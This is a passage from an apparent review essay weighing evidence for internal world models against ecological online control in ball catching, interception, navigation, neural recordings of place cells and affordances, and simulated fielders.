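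If gravity were 10 percent stronger than on Earth but the fielder assumed the usual value, the fielder would expect a 3.5-second flight to last 3.85 seconds and the ball to carry about 4 metres further than it does. The cancellation rule leads to a different error. For a given flight time and landing point, optical acceleration grows in proportion to gravity, so a fielder cancelling it should respond more strongly, both forwards to short balls and backwards to long ones.

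Aguado and López-Moliner tested twelve people in virtual reality headsets and excluded one whose eye-tracking data were too noisy. Each participant tossed a real football back and forth with the experimenter, then ran for 900 virtual ones. The balls started 40 metres away, stayed up for 3.15 to 3.85 seconds and came down 3 metres in front of, behind or to the side of where the participant had been standing. Gravity was normal, 10 percent weaker or 10 percent stronger, and the ball's diameter varied by the same proportions. The ball vanished after 90 percent of its flight. Participants kept heading for where they thought it would land and pressed a button when they thought it was back at eye level.

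Gravity clearly affected the direction in which people ran (η² = 0.19, where η² measures how much of the variation a factor explains). In stronger gravity, people stayed further from the ball. Their paths bulged more when they ran forwards and curved less when they ran back, as expected if they were overestimating the flight time. The ball's size had no reliable effect on their paths (η² = 0.005).

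To fit the paths, the predictive model had to give Earth's gravity a weight of 0.192 and the simulated gravity a weight of 0.808. With those weights, the error in the example above shrinks to about 0.06 seconds, or 70 centimetres. People were therefore relying mostly on something close to the simulated gravity, with a small correction from their expectation of Earth's gravity. Aguado and López-Moliner point out that a combination of optical variables could have revealed the simulated gravity.

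Both models fitted the runners' speeds well. The predictive model explained 98 percent of the variation in sideways speed and 98.3 percent in depth, while the cancellation rule explained 94 and 96 percent. The cancellation rule did not capture how people slowed their sideways running after about 1.5 seconds, and the predictive model did not capture the effect of gravity on sideways speed. Because the predictive model had an extra parameter, the weight on Earth's gravity, Aguado and López-Moliner gave the cancellation rule additional freedom for the unusual gravities. The rule still could not reproduce the direction of gravity's effect, which is stronger evidence for the predictive model than its slightly better fit.

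Expectation had a stronger influence on the button presses. People pressed too late in strong gravity and too early for large balls, and a weight of about 0.5 on the familiar values described both errors. The ball was out of sight by then, so it makes sense that they relied on what they already knew.

Several features of the experiment may have favoured prediction. Participants never found out whether they had missed, so they could not correct a bias as players do in practice. They also had to say when an invisible ball would come down, which nobody has to do in a real catch. The simulation left out air resistance. Aguado and López-Moliner estimate that this could put their model's timing out by up to 10 percent on a real field. Under normal gravity the two models are almost indistinguishable, so the results do not contradict those of Fink and colleagues.

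An estimate of the landing point would be a world model, but the experiment excludes only one optical rule. Another rule might be tuned to Earth's gravity without predicting anything. Aguado and López-Moliner lean towards treating gravity as a constraint that helps explain what vision can achieve. They do not claim that the brain represents gravity and draws inferences from it.

### Targets that disappear

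Hiding the target is a more direct test, because online control needs current information, while an internal model should be able to guide movement for a while without it. *Intercepting a moving target* (Zhao and Warren, 2017) summarises their 2015 review, which found that catching, reaching, driving and walking all get rapidly worse when people cannot see. People who look at a target and then walk to it blind do about as well as sighted walkers up to 9 metres, but become much less consistent from 12 metres on. Drivers who change lanes easily in normal light fail to straighten up in the new lane if the view disappears, even with feedback after each attempt.

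The blind-walking results do not support a purely online account, because people walked accurately for as far as 9 metres without visual information. Zhao and Warren accept that people can use a remembered location when they have to, but deny that an internal model guides movement in ordinary conditions, when people can see. Blind walking to a stationary target is not evidence for a world model, because it requires only a remembered location.

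A moving target is a better test, since its remembered position soon goes out of date. To intercept one on foot, it is enough to keep its bearing constant, which is also how sailors recognise that two ships are going to collide. Brett Fajen and Warren had written this as a rule for steering,

φ̈ = −bφ̇ + kψ̇(d + c),

where φ is the walker's heading, ψ the target's bearing, d its distance, and b, k and c are constants. If the bearing drifts to the right, the walker turns right until the drift stops.

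Ten people walked to intercept a green bar that moved across a virtual room at 0.6, 0.8 or 1 metre a second. After 2.5 seconds the bar passed behind a screen that left it clear, blurred it to one of four degrees, or hid it completely for the remaining 3.6 to 4.2 seconds. Zhao and Warren reasoned that if people had an accurate, lasting model of the bar's motion, their errors would stay small at every level of blur. With a rougher model, errors would grow with blur until the model became more useful than the view, then level off. If people constantly updated the model from what they saw, blur would increase their errors, but they might do better again when the bar was hidden, because the blurred view would no longer corrupt the model.

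None of these predictions held. For the two faster targets, people fell further short as the blur increased and did much worse when the bar was hidden, missing by up to a metre. They turned more for faster targets as long as they could see even a smudge, but walked more or less straight on once it was gone. Everyone intercepted the slowest target because they had already turned onto the right course before it reached the screen. A model that decays as soon as the target disappears would also fit these results, but Zhao and Warren see no reason to add one to a steering rule that already works. The experiment is good evidence that walkers do not simulate a hidden target for several seconds, but it does not rule out that they predict a fifth of a second ahead while the target is visible.

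People can nevertheless learn to anticipate a target's movement. In experiments for Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Locomotor Interception of a Moving Target* (2015), walkers learned to adjust their heading before the target changed speed. If the target was then hidden, they turned by the same angle whatever its new speed. They had learned when to turn, but had not learned a model of how the target moves.

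Evidence for richer predictions comes mostly from shorter disappearances. Bosco, Delle Monache and Lacquaniti (2012), in *Catching What We Can't See*, showed 24 people a baseball scene on a screen. Participants moved a fielder with a mouse and clicked to catch the ball. During its descent the ball sometimes began to move as if weightless or as if gravity had doubled, and in one of two sessions it disappeared half a second later, leaving 0.75 to 1.25 seconds of invisible flight. People who had never seen these altered flights in full made errors consistent with expecting Earth's gravity. The others, who had watched the complete flights in a session about a month earlier, took the altered motion into account. People's responses to an invisible ball therefore depend on what they have learned about how balls move, and they retain this learning for weeks. The second group may instead have learned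 which click goes with which last glimpse of the ball, as a defender of online control could argue, but such a rule would contain much of the same information as a prediction.

The eye movements of drivers are harder to explain without internal representations. In the second experiment of *Humans Use Predictive Gaze Strategies to Target Waypoints for Steering*, twelve people steered along a winding track marked only by spots on a plain grey ground. A new spot appeared every 0.75 seconds, 2 seconds ahead of the car, except that a quarter of the spots were missing. Drivers still moved their eyes to where the missing spot should have been, although other spots were in view. Nothing visible marked those places, so the drivers must have had an internal representation of the next point on the track, which was wrong when the spot was missing. This is evidence that prediction guides gaze, but the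 steering itself may have used only what the drivers saw once they looked there.

Two experiments from March 2026 hid the target for shorter times or more selectively. Jang (2026), in *Predictive and prospective control strategies of elite batters during interception tasks*, had 15 college baseball players tap a dot as it reached the far side of a touchscreen. Hiding the first third of its path, the last third or both did not affect their timing errors. Spatial accuracy fell when the first third was hidden, and fell most when both were. Jang concludes that the players had an internal model for timing, but even the slowest dot was invisible for only about a quarter of a second at a time, so assuming that it kept the same speed would have been nearly enough to time the tap.

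In *Predictive and Reactive Control During Interception*, Treviño, Martín and colleagues (2026) had people use a joystick to chase a target with a cursor. The target changed direction at random every half second, and the researchers hid either the target or the cursor. When the target was hidden, people's movements matched its future positions less well. Hiding the cursor made little difference, which Treviño and colleagues attribute to an internal estimate of its position. However, the joystick's angle determined the cursor's movement, so the feel of the stick could have supplied much of that estimate.

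### Time to contact

Catching also requires closing the hand at the right moment, and the best-known ecological account of this concerns objects that come straight at a person. An object of width s at distance d fills an angle of about s/d. If it approaches at speed v, the angle grows at a rate of sv/d². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

τ = (s/d) / (sv/d²) = d/v,

which is the time left until contact. A ball that fills 1 degree and is growing by half a degree a second will arrive in 2 seconds, whatever its size, distance or speed. Researchers call this ratio tau. It was an attractive idea for Gibson's followers because a quantity that seems to need two measurements and a division is available in the expanding image itself.

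But tau equals the time to contact only when the object approaches at constant speed. If someone drops a ball onto your head from 5 metres above it, after half a second tau is 0.77 seconds, but the ball will hit you in 0.51. Tau is also of little use at long range. A baseball 40 metres away and approaching at 20 metres a second expands by about 0.0009 radians a second, and people are poor at comparing rates of expansion below about 0.004. Nor does tau help with something that crosses the field of view without coming closer. Márquez and Treviño (2026), in *Mechanisms of Visuomotor Interception*, a review of the field, conclude that tau is neither necessary nor sufficient for judging time to contact, and that people combine it with other cues according to the situation. Tau is therefore a real source of information, but a less general one than its supporters had hoped.

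### Delay and the case for forward models

A fielder sees the ball with a slight delay, even when watching it continuously. Márquez and Treviño estimate that the brain takes 50 to 75 milliseconds to process visual motion, and that 150 to 250 milliseconds pass between seeing something and correcting a movement in response. In a fifth of a second, a ball travelling at 20 metres a second covers 4 metres. The standard solution is a forward model, in which the brain keeps a copy of each movement command, combines it with an estimate of the body's current state, and predicts the upcoming sensory input. It can then correct a movement before that input arrives.

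In *Catching fly balls*, Kistemaker, Faber and Beek (2009) noted that the studies supporting Chapman's rule had ignored both this delay and the time a fielder takes to accelerate, and they included both in a simulation. According to Aguado and López-Moliner's 2021 review, such simulations do not match real catches, so at least a minimal prediction seems necessary. In *If it looks like online control, it is probably model-based control*, Straub and Rothkopf (2024) found something similar for interception on foot. With a delay of 100 or 200 milliseconds and realistic noise, a simulated walker using the constant-bearing rule often missed, while one that used a model still succeeded at least three-quarters of the time.

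These results count against particular online rules. Straub and Rothkopf's online walker acted only on the latest observation and had no inner state, whereas their other walker had access to the length of the delay. Bingham's control models show that reaching, at least, can stay stable without a forward model. Nobody has yet shown that one of these models could guide a fielder to a fly ball.

Experiments on how people adapt to new forces provide evidence that does not depend on simulated catchers. In a 1994 study, Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi asked people to move the handle of a robot arm to a target while the robot pushed the hand off course with a force that depended on the hand's speed. The hand's path was badly bent at first but straightened with practice. When the robot unexpectedly stopped pushing, the path bent the opposite way.

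This after-effect shows that people had learned to push against a force they expected. If they had only stiffened the arm by tensing the muscles on both sides, it would have gone straight when the robot's force disappeared. They need not have learned a forward model, because a rule that turns a desired movement directly into a suitable push would leave the same after-effect without predicting any sensation. Ecological psychologists would call the change recalibration, as they do when people misjudge gaps after taking off a headset, but the label adds little here. The calibration compensates for a particular force and misdirects the arm when that force is gone, so it meets the usual conditions for a representation.

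### Mixed control, and paths that look alike

By 2026 many researchers had stopped asking whether interception is predictive or online. Márquez and Treviño describe a continuum in which people first move roughly towards where the target is going, then correct their course as new information comes in. The balance depends on how much they can see and how much time they have. Treviño and colleagues measured this balance from moment to moment by how far a person's gaze or cursor led or trailed the target, and found that people shifted between leading and trailing within a single attempt. *Look, predict, intercept* proposes that people first steer by optic flow and then switch to model-based prediction.

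Accounts of this kind fit the evidence better than either extreme, but a mixture in variable proportions can fit almost any result unless a theorist says beforehand what should change the proportions. The measurements do not solve this problem, because a cursor may be ahead of its target either because someone predicted the target's path or because a steering rule such as constant bearing leads to the same place. Márquez and Treviño add that robots trained by model-free learning also move in ways that look anticipatory.

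Straub and Rothkopf adjusted the constants of the bearing rule to match the average paths of their model-based walker, then did the reverse, and each controller closely reproduced the other's paths. Fitting either controller to average human paths therefore cannot show whether people have an internal model. The two simulated walkers differed, however, in how widely their paths scattered as noise and delay increased. Straub and Rothkopf suggest looking for the same difference in people, but most studies of interception report only the average path.

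## Navigation experiments and brain recordings

In the interception experiments, people soon made errors after losing sight of a fast-moving target. Yet animals return to nests and food they have not seen for hours, even though the light reaching them when they set out may not specify where those places are. Clark and Toribio would call finding the way back a representation-hungry problem. Navigation also suits experiments, because researchers can move the animal, the goal or the walls and see where the animal goes.

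### Rats, ants and places out of sight

The American psychologist Edward Tolman argued in 1948 that a rat learning a maze acquires a "cognitive map", not just a sequence of turns. In a 1930 experiment he ran with Charles Honzik, rats could reach food by a short, medium or long path, and the short and medium paths shared their last stretch. The rats preferred shorter paths. When a barrier blocked the short path before the shared stretch, they took the medium path. When the barrier was on the shared stretch, most of them went back and took the long path without trying the medium one. A rat that had only learned to prefer shorter paths would have tried the medium path both times.

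In 1946 Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish taught rats a roundabout path to food, then blocked it and offered 18 straight alleys fanning out from the start. The most popular alley, which 36 percent of the rats chose, led almost exactly to where the food had been. But a lamp hung near the food box, so the rats may have headed for the light. Warren, Rothman and colleagues (2017), in *Wormholes in virtual space*, point out that many other apparently new shortcuts have equally simple explanations, such as a familiar view or landmark.

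Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* provide cleaner evidence. A forager wanders over bare ground, often for more than a hundred metres, and runs home in a nearly straight line once it finds food. It does this by path integration, which means keeping a running total of the directions and distances it has travelled. If the ant covers distance dᵢ in direction θᵢ on each stretch i, the way home is

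home = −Σ dᵢ (cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ).

An ant that goes 30 metres east and then 40 metres north to reach food should run 50 metres in a direction 37 degrees west of south to return straight to its nest. In displacement tests, experimenters pick the ant up at the food and release it elsewhere. If they release it 100 metres further east, it runs the same 50 metres in the same direction and then searches in loops about 100 metres east of its nest.

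In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf let ants walk 10 metres to food, then glued stilts to the legs of some and shortened the legs of others. On the way back, the ants on stilts walked about 15 metres before they began searching for the nest, and the ants with shortened legs walked less than 6. The ants apparently measured distance by something like a count of steps, and repeated the outward count with strides of a different length.

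The ant's running total is a representation by the definition used here, because it stands for the position of the nest, steers the ant for that reason, and is wrong after the ant is moved. "Attunement" describes it poorly, because the total is different on every trip. But it gives only the direction and distance to the nest. It contains nothing about the ground in between and does not predict what the ant will meet there. The psychologist C. R. Gallistel went further, taking path integration as evidence that ants have a metric map. *Computation and cognitive maps* replies that ants violate symmetry, the rule that A is as far from B as B is from A, and that a looser network of places and paths fits their behaviour better.

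### An impossible maze

The same choice arises for people, who might know a neighbourhood in several ways. A set of learned routes is a list of instructions, such as "left at the well, then right". A graph records places and the paths that connect them, like a plan of an underground railway, so a person can combine parts of different routes. The graph may also have labels giving the rough length of each path and angle of each junction. A metric map assigns every place a position in a common frame, so a person can work out the distance and direction between any two places.

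In an ordinary maze, a labelled graph and a metric map lead to much the same shortcuts. Warren and colleagues therefore built a maze that no flat map can represent correctly. Thirty-nine participants wore headsets and walked through a virtual hedge maze 11 metres square, where a separate corridor led from a home base to each of eight objects. For 20 of the participants, the maze had two wormholes. When they crossed an invisible line in a corridor, the computer rotated the maze by 90 degrees and put them in a different corridor that looked the same. They reached the cactus at one spot on the laboratory floor if they went straight from home, and at another spot 6 metres away if they went to the bookcase and then through a wormhole.

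Everyone practised walking from home to each object along the direct corridors, which had no wormholes, so they had the information needed to give each object one position. Half then had to find their way from one object to another inside the maze. The others walked to an object, the hedges vanished, and they had to walk straight across bare ground to where another object should be. Each kind of knowledge predicts something different:

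| What people have learned | New routes through the maze | Shortcuts across bare ground |
|---|---|---|
| A set of routes | None | No basis for any |
| A graph without labels | Yes, with no preference for shorter ones | In random directions |
| A labelled graph | Yes, usually shorter ones | 45 degrees off, towards the wormhole's version of the target |
| A metric map | Yes, usually shorter ones | Towards the target's true position |

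People learned the wormhole maze about as quickly as the ordinary one, needing 1.8 attempts per object compared with 1.6. When a wormhole offered a shorter route, they took it 84 percent of the time. Their shortcuts were off by an average of 37 degrees towards the target's position as reached through the wormhole, whereas people in the ordinary maze were off by 4 degrees. In a second experiment, 11 people walked to several neighbouring objects from the same starting point. In 66 percent of cases, they placed an object on the wrong side of its neighbour. Only one person in the two experiments noticed anything odd about the maze.

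The main evidence against the idea that people learn only a set of routes comes from an earlier study, Chrastil and Warren's *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs* (2014). People explored a new environment freely, and the routes and detours they later used most often were ones they had not travelled while learning. Muryy and Glennerster (2021), in *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments*, also used impossible mazes. People usually found the shortest route, even though an earlier study had shown gross errors when they pointed to objects. Habit still had some influence, since at a junction they tended to take whichever turn had led them to a target before.

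Warren and colleagues concluded that people have a labelled graph and no metric map. Baumann and Mallot (2023), in *Metric information in cognitive maps*, showed that the data are also compatible with a metric map. They took a labelled graph of the wormhole maze and used a computer to place its junctions on a flat plane so that the distances and angles matched the labels as closely as possible. The result is a metric map, though a badly distorted one. It predicted people's shortcuts about as well as the graph did, with average errors of 15 and 2 degrees in the two experiments, compared with 12 and 6 degrees for the graph.

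Baumann and Mallot prefer the distorted map, partly because it did much better than the labelled graph on a statistical score that penalises a model for its adjustable numbers. They counted 82 for the map and 162 for the graph. That penalty is hard to justify, because they took the graph's labels from the maze and calculated the map from those labels, so they had not adjusted either set to fit the shortcuts people took. They did use the shortcuts to choose between two possible maps, and the one they chose matched the labels less closely. Their better argument is that with a map, an improved measurement of one corridor can correct the estimates for all the others. The shortcuts are strong evidence against an accurate map, but there were too few participants to decide between a labelled graph and a distorted map.

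### Wayfinding as perception

Gibson denied that finding one's way requires a map. On his account, a traveller passes through a series of vistas, each made up of what is visible from one region, such as a room, street or valley. At a doorway, a corner or the brow of a hill, the next vista gradually comes into view, and stepping back hides it again. Someone who has explored enough perceives how the vistas connect. Gibson compared this to "being everywhere at once" rather than having a bird's-eye view. In the 1980s, the psychologist Harry Heft developed the idea, treating a route as information that, like a tune, takes time to perceive.

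Some of the evidence fits Gibson's account well. Warren and colleagues note that people who have only watched a new environment go by, without walking through it, can find routes and detours, but their shortcuts are barely better than chance. People seem to learn from a sequence of views how places connect, but not how far apart they are. The wormhole mazes also support Gibson's doubts about the bird's-eye view.

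But the account redescribes what the traveller knows without explaining how that knowledge guides a choice. When a corridor is blocked, the traveller has to choose a different sequence of vistas, none of which is in sight. Warren's *Non-Euclidean navigation* (2019) accepts this. It reserves online control for goals in view, and says that finding a way to goals beyond the range of the senses "entails some knowledge of the environment". A labelled graph records which place a corridor leads to, and so predicts the result of taking it. This makes the graph a world model in the sense used here, unlike the ant's arrow.

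Representationalists would put the boundary elsewhere. In *Computational elements of natural vision*, Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025) report that people crossing rough ground choose paths that are flatter than the alternatives over about the next five steps. Rothkopf and Hayhoe interpret this as planning with an internal model. However, the ground is usually in view, so the walkers might be able to see which way is flatter.

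### Place cells, grid cells and replay

Tolman had only behavioural evidence for his cognitive map. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported cells in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, that fired when a rat was in one part of its enclosure and were mostly silent elsewhere. O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel argued in 1978 that these place cells were Tolman's map. In 2005 Edvard and May-Britt Moser's group described grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. Each grid cell fires at many points, arranged in a regular triangular pattern across the floor. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026), Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues describe the grid as a coordinate system that the animal updates by path integration, while place cells pick out particular locations.

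A cell that fires when a rat is near a cactus is weak evidence of a map, because the cell might be responding to the sight of the cactus. When experimenters rearrange landmarks, place cells often shift where they fire, as they would if they were detecting something in the surroundings. Many keep firing in the right places after the lights go out, but the rat can still feel the floor and its own movements, so the cells may be responding to those sensations.

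The better evidence comes from moments when the firing does not match the animal's location. When a rat stands still at a fork in a maze, the place cells for one branch may fire in order, as if the rat were running along it. Pezzulo and colleagues call these forward sweeps. During rest and sleep, place cells fire in sequences that correspond to whole paths, which researchers call replay. A path that takes a rat several seconds to run may be replayed in a fifth of a second or less. In 2010 Anoopum Gupta and colleagues found sequences for paths that a rat could have taken but never had. Nothing reaching the rat's senses at that moment could supply such a sequence, so it cannot be a response to current information.

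It is less certain that rats use these sequences to plan. In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded rats in an arena with 36 small wells, one of which repeatedly held food on a given day. Just before a rat set off for that well, the sequences tended to run from its current position to the well, often close to the path it then took. But in 2021 Anna Gillespie and colleagues found that replay in a maze with many arms mostly represented places where the rat had been rewarded earlier or that it had not visited recently, rather than the arm it was about to choose. Such replay could maintain old memories without contributing to the next decision.

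Pezzulo and colleagues cite evidence that grid patterns and some hippocampal sequences exist before an animal has explored anything, and suggest that movement later aligns them with the world. Until that happens, a sequence does not represent any path, so an orderly pattern of brain activity is not by itself a map.

### Altering the cells

Recordings show only that neural firing is correlated with behaviour. To find out whether an animal uses the firing, experimenters have to change it. In 2012 Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues used brief electrical pulses to interrupt the bursts of activity in which replay occurs, while rats were awake in a W-shaped maze. The rats became worse at choices that depended on remembering which arm they had last visited, although their place cells still fired in the right places. This shows that the bursts matter for these choices, but because interrupting a burst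 erases everything in it, the experiment did not reveal what information the missing sequences carried.

It is more informative to steer an animal to a particular place, as Gaetan de Lavilléon and colleagues did with mice in 2015. While a mouse slept, they recorded a single place cell and stimulated a reward pathway in the brain each time the cell fired. When it woke, the mouse went straight to the part of the arena where that cell normally fired, though it had never received a reward there. In 2020 Nick Robinson, Michael Häusser and colleagues used light to activate a few place cells in mice running along a virtual corridor. Activating cells that normally fired where the mice got a drink made the mice start licking elsewhere in the corridor, as if they had reached the drink location.

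These results come close to the test proposed in the philosophical arguments, in which researchers alter an inner state and the agent heads for the wrong location. The sleeping mouse is the stronger case because there was nothing in view for it to associate with the reward. Neither experiment blocked the direct route to see whether the mouse would find another. Doing so with a gate across the arena would help to distinguish a stored location from a learned tendency to run in one direction.

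In 2019 Jonathan Green, Gaby Maimon and colleagues made a similar change in fruit flies, which have a ring of neurons whose activity indicates which way the fly is facing. While a tethered fly walked in a straight line, they shifted that activity to a different part of the ring. The fly turned until the activity was back where it had been, and so walked in the wrong direction. The signal represents only the fly's current heading, but the fly plainly uses it.

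In 2023 Chongxi Lai, Albert Lee and colleagues connected rats' hippocampal activity to a virtual reality display. The rats learned to produce the pattern for a distant goal, and so to move themselves or an object towards it on the screen, without physically walking there. Rats can therefore control such patterns to some extent, which makes it more plausible that they could use them to consider places they are not in. (Artificial navigators develop maps too, and researchers can alter those far more precisely.)

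### Objects within reach

Other recordings concern actions that are possible here and now, which is closer to what Gibson meant by an affordance. In the 1990s Hideo Sakata, Akira Murata and colleagues recorded from the anterior intraparietal area (AIP), a small region of the parietal cortex, while monkeys looked at and grasped objects such as rings, plates and cubes. Many neurons preferred one shape, and some fired when the monkey looked at an object it was not going to grasp. AIP has strong connections with premotor area F5. Canonical neurons in F5, discussed in *Grasping affordance judgments depend on the object emotional value* (2024), link the sight of an object to the grip that suits it.

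A shape detector would also respond to rings and cubes, so such responses alone do not show that the anterior intraparietal area (AIP) serves grasping. The evidence that it does comes from a 1994 experiment in which Vittorio Gallese and colleagues temporarily silenced part of AIP with a drug. The monkeys could still reach for a small object, but they no longer shaped their fingers to fit it as they reached, and corrected their grip only after touching it. The experiment showed that the monkeys use AIP activity in grasping, but not that the activity describes the object, because silencing activity that simply set the fingers' positions would cause the same failure.

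The case of the patient D.F. suggests that the brain does not need a description of an object to shape the hand for grasping it. Carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988 damaged parts of her visual cortex, and she could no longer recognise objects by their shape. Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues tested her with a slot that could be turned to any angle. When asked to show the slot's angle by tilting a card, without reaching towards it, she was often far off, but when asked to post the card through the slot, she turned it correctly as her hand moved and seldom missed. Later scans showed activity in her equivalent of AIP when she grasped objects.

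Milner and Goodale concluded that vision has two partly separate pathways. The ventral pathway, which runs to the underside of the brain, recognises things, and the dorsal pathway, which runs to the parietal cortex, guides movements. Joel Norman proposed in 2002 that the ventral pathway works more or less as representationalists say and the dorsal one as Gibson said. D.F.'s reaction to delay fits his proposal. If she had to wait two seconds after an object disappeared before miming the grasp, her fingers no longer opened to suit its size, although other people's still did, so her hand seems to have depended on current vision.

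D.F.'s case is less clear-cut than textbooks suggest. Thomas Schenk reported in 2012 that her grip matched an object's size only when she touched an object at the end of at least some of her movements, so touch may have kept her hand calibrated. Norman's division also supports only part of Gibson's view. Gibson thought people could *see* that a slot affords posting, but D.F. could post the card without being able to say how the slot was turned.

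### Two targets at once

Most situations offer more than one action. Paul Cisek's 2007 affordance competition hypothesis is that the brain prepares several in parallel, and that information about their likely value biases the competition between them. On the older view, the brain first decides what to do and then plans the movement.

Cisek had tested this with John Kalaska in 2005. A monkey saw a red and a blue spot on opposite sides of a screen. The spots disappeared, and after a delay a red or blue signal in the centre showed the monkey which side to reach to. Before the signal, two groups of neurons in the dorsal premotor cortex were active, one tuned to the red spot's direction and the other to the blue spot's. After the signal, one group became more active and the other fell silent.

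This activity seems to represent two affordances at once before the monkey decides, but an average over many trials could look the same if the monkey guessed one side on some trials and the other side on the rest. In 2018 Brian Dekleva, Konrad Kording and Lee Miller recorded many premotor neurons at once to examine single trials, and found signs of only one plan at a time. Some evidence suggests that such activity influences choices. In 2015 Vassilios Christopoulos and colleagues silenced a parietal area involved in reaching. Monkeys who were free to choose between two targets then reached less often to the side opposite the silenced area, but their choices of where to look did not change.

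Even if Cisek is right, his experiment does not support Gibson's theory of perception. The two groups of neurons stayed active after the spots had gone, so they kept a record of two possible reaches whose targets the monkey could no longer see. Pezzulo and colleagues, including Cisek, now treat affordances as parts of a predictive model. In their account, an animal values an action partly for the further actions it will make possible, as when a monkey walks out along a branch to bring a fruit within reach. Unlike Gibson's walker, who sees what the ledge affords, the monkey has to predict what it will be able to do at the end of the branch.

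### Scenes for walking and swimming

Human brain scans have extended this work from objects to whole scenes. *Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior* (Bartnik, Groen and colleagues, 2025) asked whether the visual cortex represents how a person could move through a place. An early report on the project, *Humans and CNNs see differently* (Bartnik and Groen, 2023), describes the design. Online, 152 people labelled 231 photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes for possible actions (walking, cycling, driving, swimming, boating and climbing), objects, materials and other properties. Volunteers then viewed 90 of the photographs in a scanner. In different sessions they named possible actions, named objects, or did an unrelated task at the centre of the screen.

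For each of the 4,005 possible pairs of the 90 photographs, the researchers calculated how differently people had labelled the two scenes for action and how differently a region of the brain had responded to them. If pairs with more similar labels generally produce more similar brain responses, the region contains information related to action. For example, a lake and a river would be alike on both measures, while a lake and a staircase would differ on both.

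In the 2023 report on 12 people, action labels matched the responses of three scene-processing regions better than any other property did. The action labels were also fairly distinct. Their average correlation with labels for other properties, such as objects and materials, was 0.30, while those other labels correlated with one another at 0.61. The group had scanned 20 people by the time of *Unveiling task-dependent action affordance representations* (2024), which reported that all the other properties together explained only about 20 percent of the variation in the action labels.

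That report described the brain patterns as dependent on the task, because they matched people's labels better when the volunteers named actions or objects than when they did the unrelated task. The 2025 paper describes the patterns as independent of the task. Both descriptions can be correct if the information is present during every task but stronger when people attend to the scene. In the University of Amsterdam's *What the human brain can do that AI can't* (2025), Groen infers from the result that the brain registers possible actions automatically.

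The researchers also compared people with deep neural networks. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes matched the action labels and the brain responses less well than they matched labels for objects. Training them on the action labels brought them closer to human judgments, but none fully captured those judgments. Groen attributes the gap to people having moved through a physical world, which the models have not. That is a guess, because the study did not vary anyone's experience of moving. GPT-4, one of the models tested, is also now several generations old. Bonner and Epstein (2018), in *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes*, had found that a network trained to classify scenes could predict how the occipital place area, one of the three regions, responds to where a person could walk. Their narrower question may explain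 the different result.

Where the brain extracts this information is also in dispute. In *Early spatiotemporal dynamics of navigational affordance coding in the dorsal visual cortex*, Zamboni, Lowndes and colleagues (2026) scanned 14 people looking at scenes with various ways out. They again found information about the possible paths in the occipital place area, but the match was strongest in early visual cortex, in the parts responding to the lower half of the visual field. Magnetic recordings detected this information about 110 milliseconds after a scene appeared. When the researchers controlled for simple image features such as the orientation of edges, this early signal weakened, but a later one, at 300 to 390 milliseconds, survived. Because paths usually lie on the floor, which is usually in the lower half of the view, some of the apparent information about affordances may be information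 about edges near the bottom of a picture.

### What a decoder can tell

All these studies rely on reading something out of brain activity. In *Where do I go?* (2025), for example, researchers trained a program to tell from electrical recordings which doors were open in a scene a person was viewing. It was right 35.8 percent of the time, compared with 14.3 percent for guessing. The recordings contained information about the doors, but this does not show that the viewer's brain read it out too. A good enough program could sort swimmable from walkable scenes using signals from the retina, which carry all the visual information the brain receives, yet few people would say that the retina represents swimming.

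Bartnik and colleagues did not test whether the activity they found guides behaviour or can be wrong, as a representation must. Researchers could start by showing people misleading scenes, such as a weed-covered lake that looks like a lawn, and checking whether the activity matches the water or the person's mistake. They could also interfere with the region. In 2016, Joshua Julian and colleagues disrupted the occipital place area with magnetic pulses, and people became worse at remembering where things were relative to a wall, but not relative to a landmark. People therefore use this region to find their way, though the experiment did not test whether they use it to see which actions are possible.

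D.F.'s case complicates this because it shows that a person can use information for one purpose but not for another. She could use the slot's angle to guide her hand, but not to answer questions about it. A program might have read that angle from her parietal cortex, but the result would not have shown which of the two tasks she could do.

Ecological psychologists interpret such findings differently, saying that the neurons resonate to information in the light. The philosopher Vicente Raja has tried to make this precise by looking for the same variable in an animal's surroundings and in its brain activity. The best example may be the neurons that Yong-Chang Wang and Barrie Frost found in the pigeon brain in 1992, which begin firing at a fixed time before an approaching object would hit the bird, whatever the object's size or speed. These neurons respond to something very like tau. They depend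 on the expanding image throughout, so saying that they "represent" the time to contact adds little to the explanation.

Many cells in AIP and the scene-processing regions might work in the same way, at least while the object or scene is in view. Replay cannot work this way, because a sleeping rat receives no light from the path being replayed. Gibson's suggestion that a perceptual system can keep operating without stimulation would account for replay, but the activity would then stand in for an absent path. When de Lavilléon's mice woke, they acted on such activity by going to a place where they had never been rewarded.

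## Simulated agents whose inner workings can be inspected

De Lavilléon's team used one place cell to change where a mouse went, but they could observe very little of its brain. In a simulation, researchers can read every inner state of an agent, set any state to a new value, and rerun the trial with everything else unchanged. They can also build two agents for the same task, one with a world model and one without, so they don't have to infer from behaviour which agent has the model. However, they must also write the simulated world, and they may leave out whatever makes the real task hard.

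### Two ways to catch the same ball

Experiments on people have not settled whether fielders cancel optical acceleration or constantly revise a prediction, because the two methods lead to such similar running paths. In *No free lunch in ball catching* (2018), Höfer, Raisch and colleagues compared how well the two methods work. They simulated a fielder with a sprinter's top speed of 11 metres a second, and launched baseballs at 20 to 40 metres a second to land up to 15 metres from where the fielder stood.

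The predictive controllers used Cartesian variables, meaning the positions and velocities of ball and fielder. At each time step, the standard version

1. takes noisy readings of where the ball and the fielder are,
2. combines them with a model of how balls fly to estimate both positions and velocities,
3. calculates when the ball will land, and
4. sets the acceleration that should bring fielder and ball together at that moment with little effort.

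The angular controllers used only the tangent of the ball's elevation angle and tried to keep that tangent rising at a steady rate, as Chapman's strategy requires.

Without disturbances, good versions of both methods brought the simulated fielder almost exactly to the ball. Delaying what the fielder saw by 200 milliseconds made little difference to either method. This weakens the argument that human fielders must use a forward model because their vision is slow. However, Höfer and colleagues measured only how close the simulated fielder got to the ball and didn't test whether it ran as people do.

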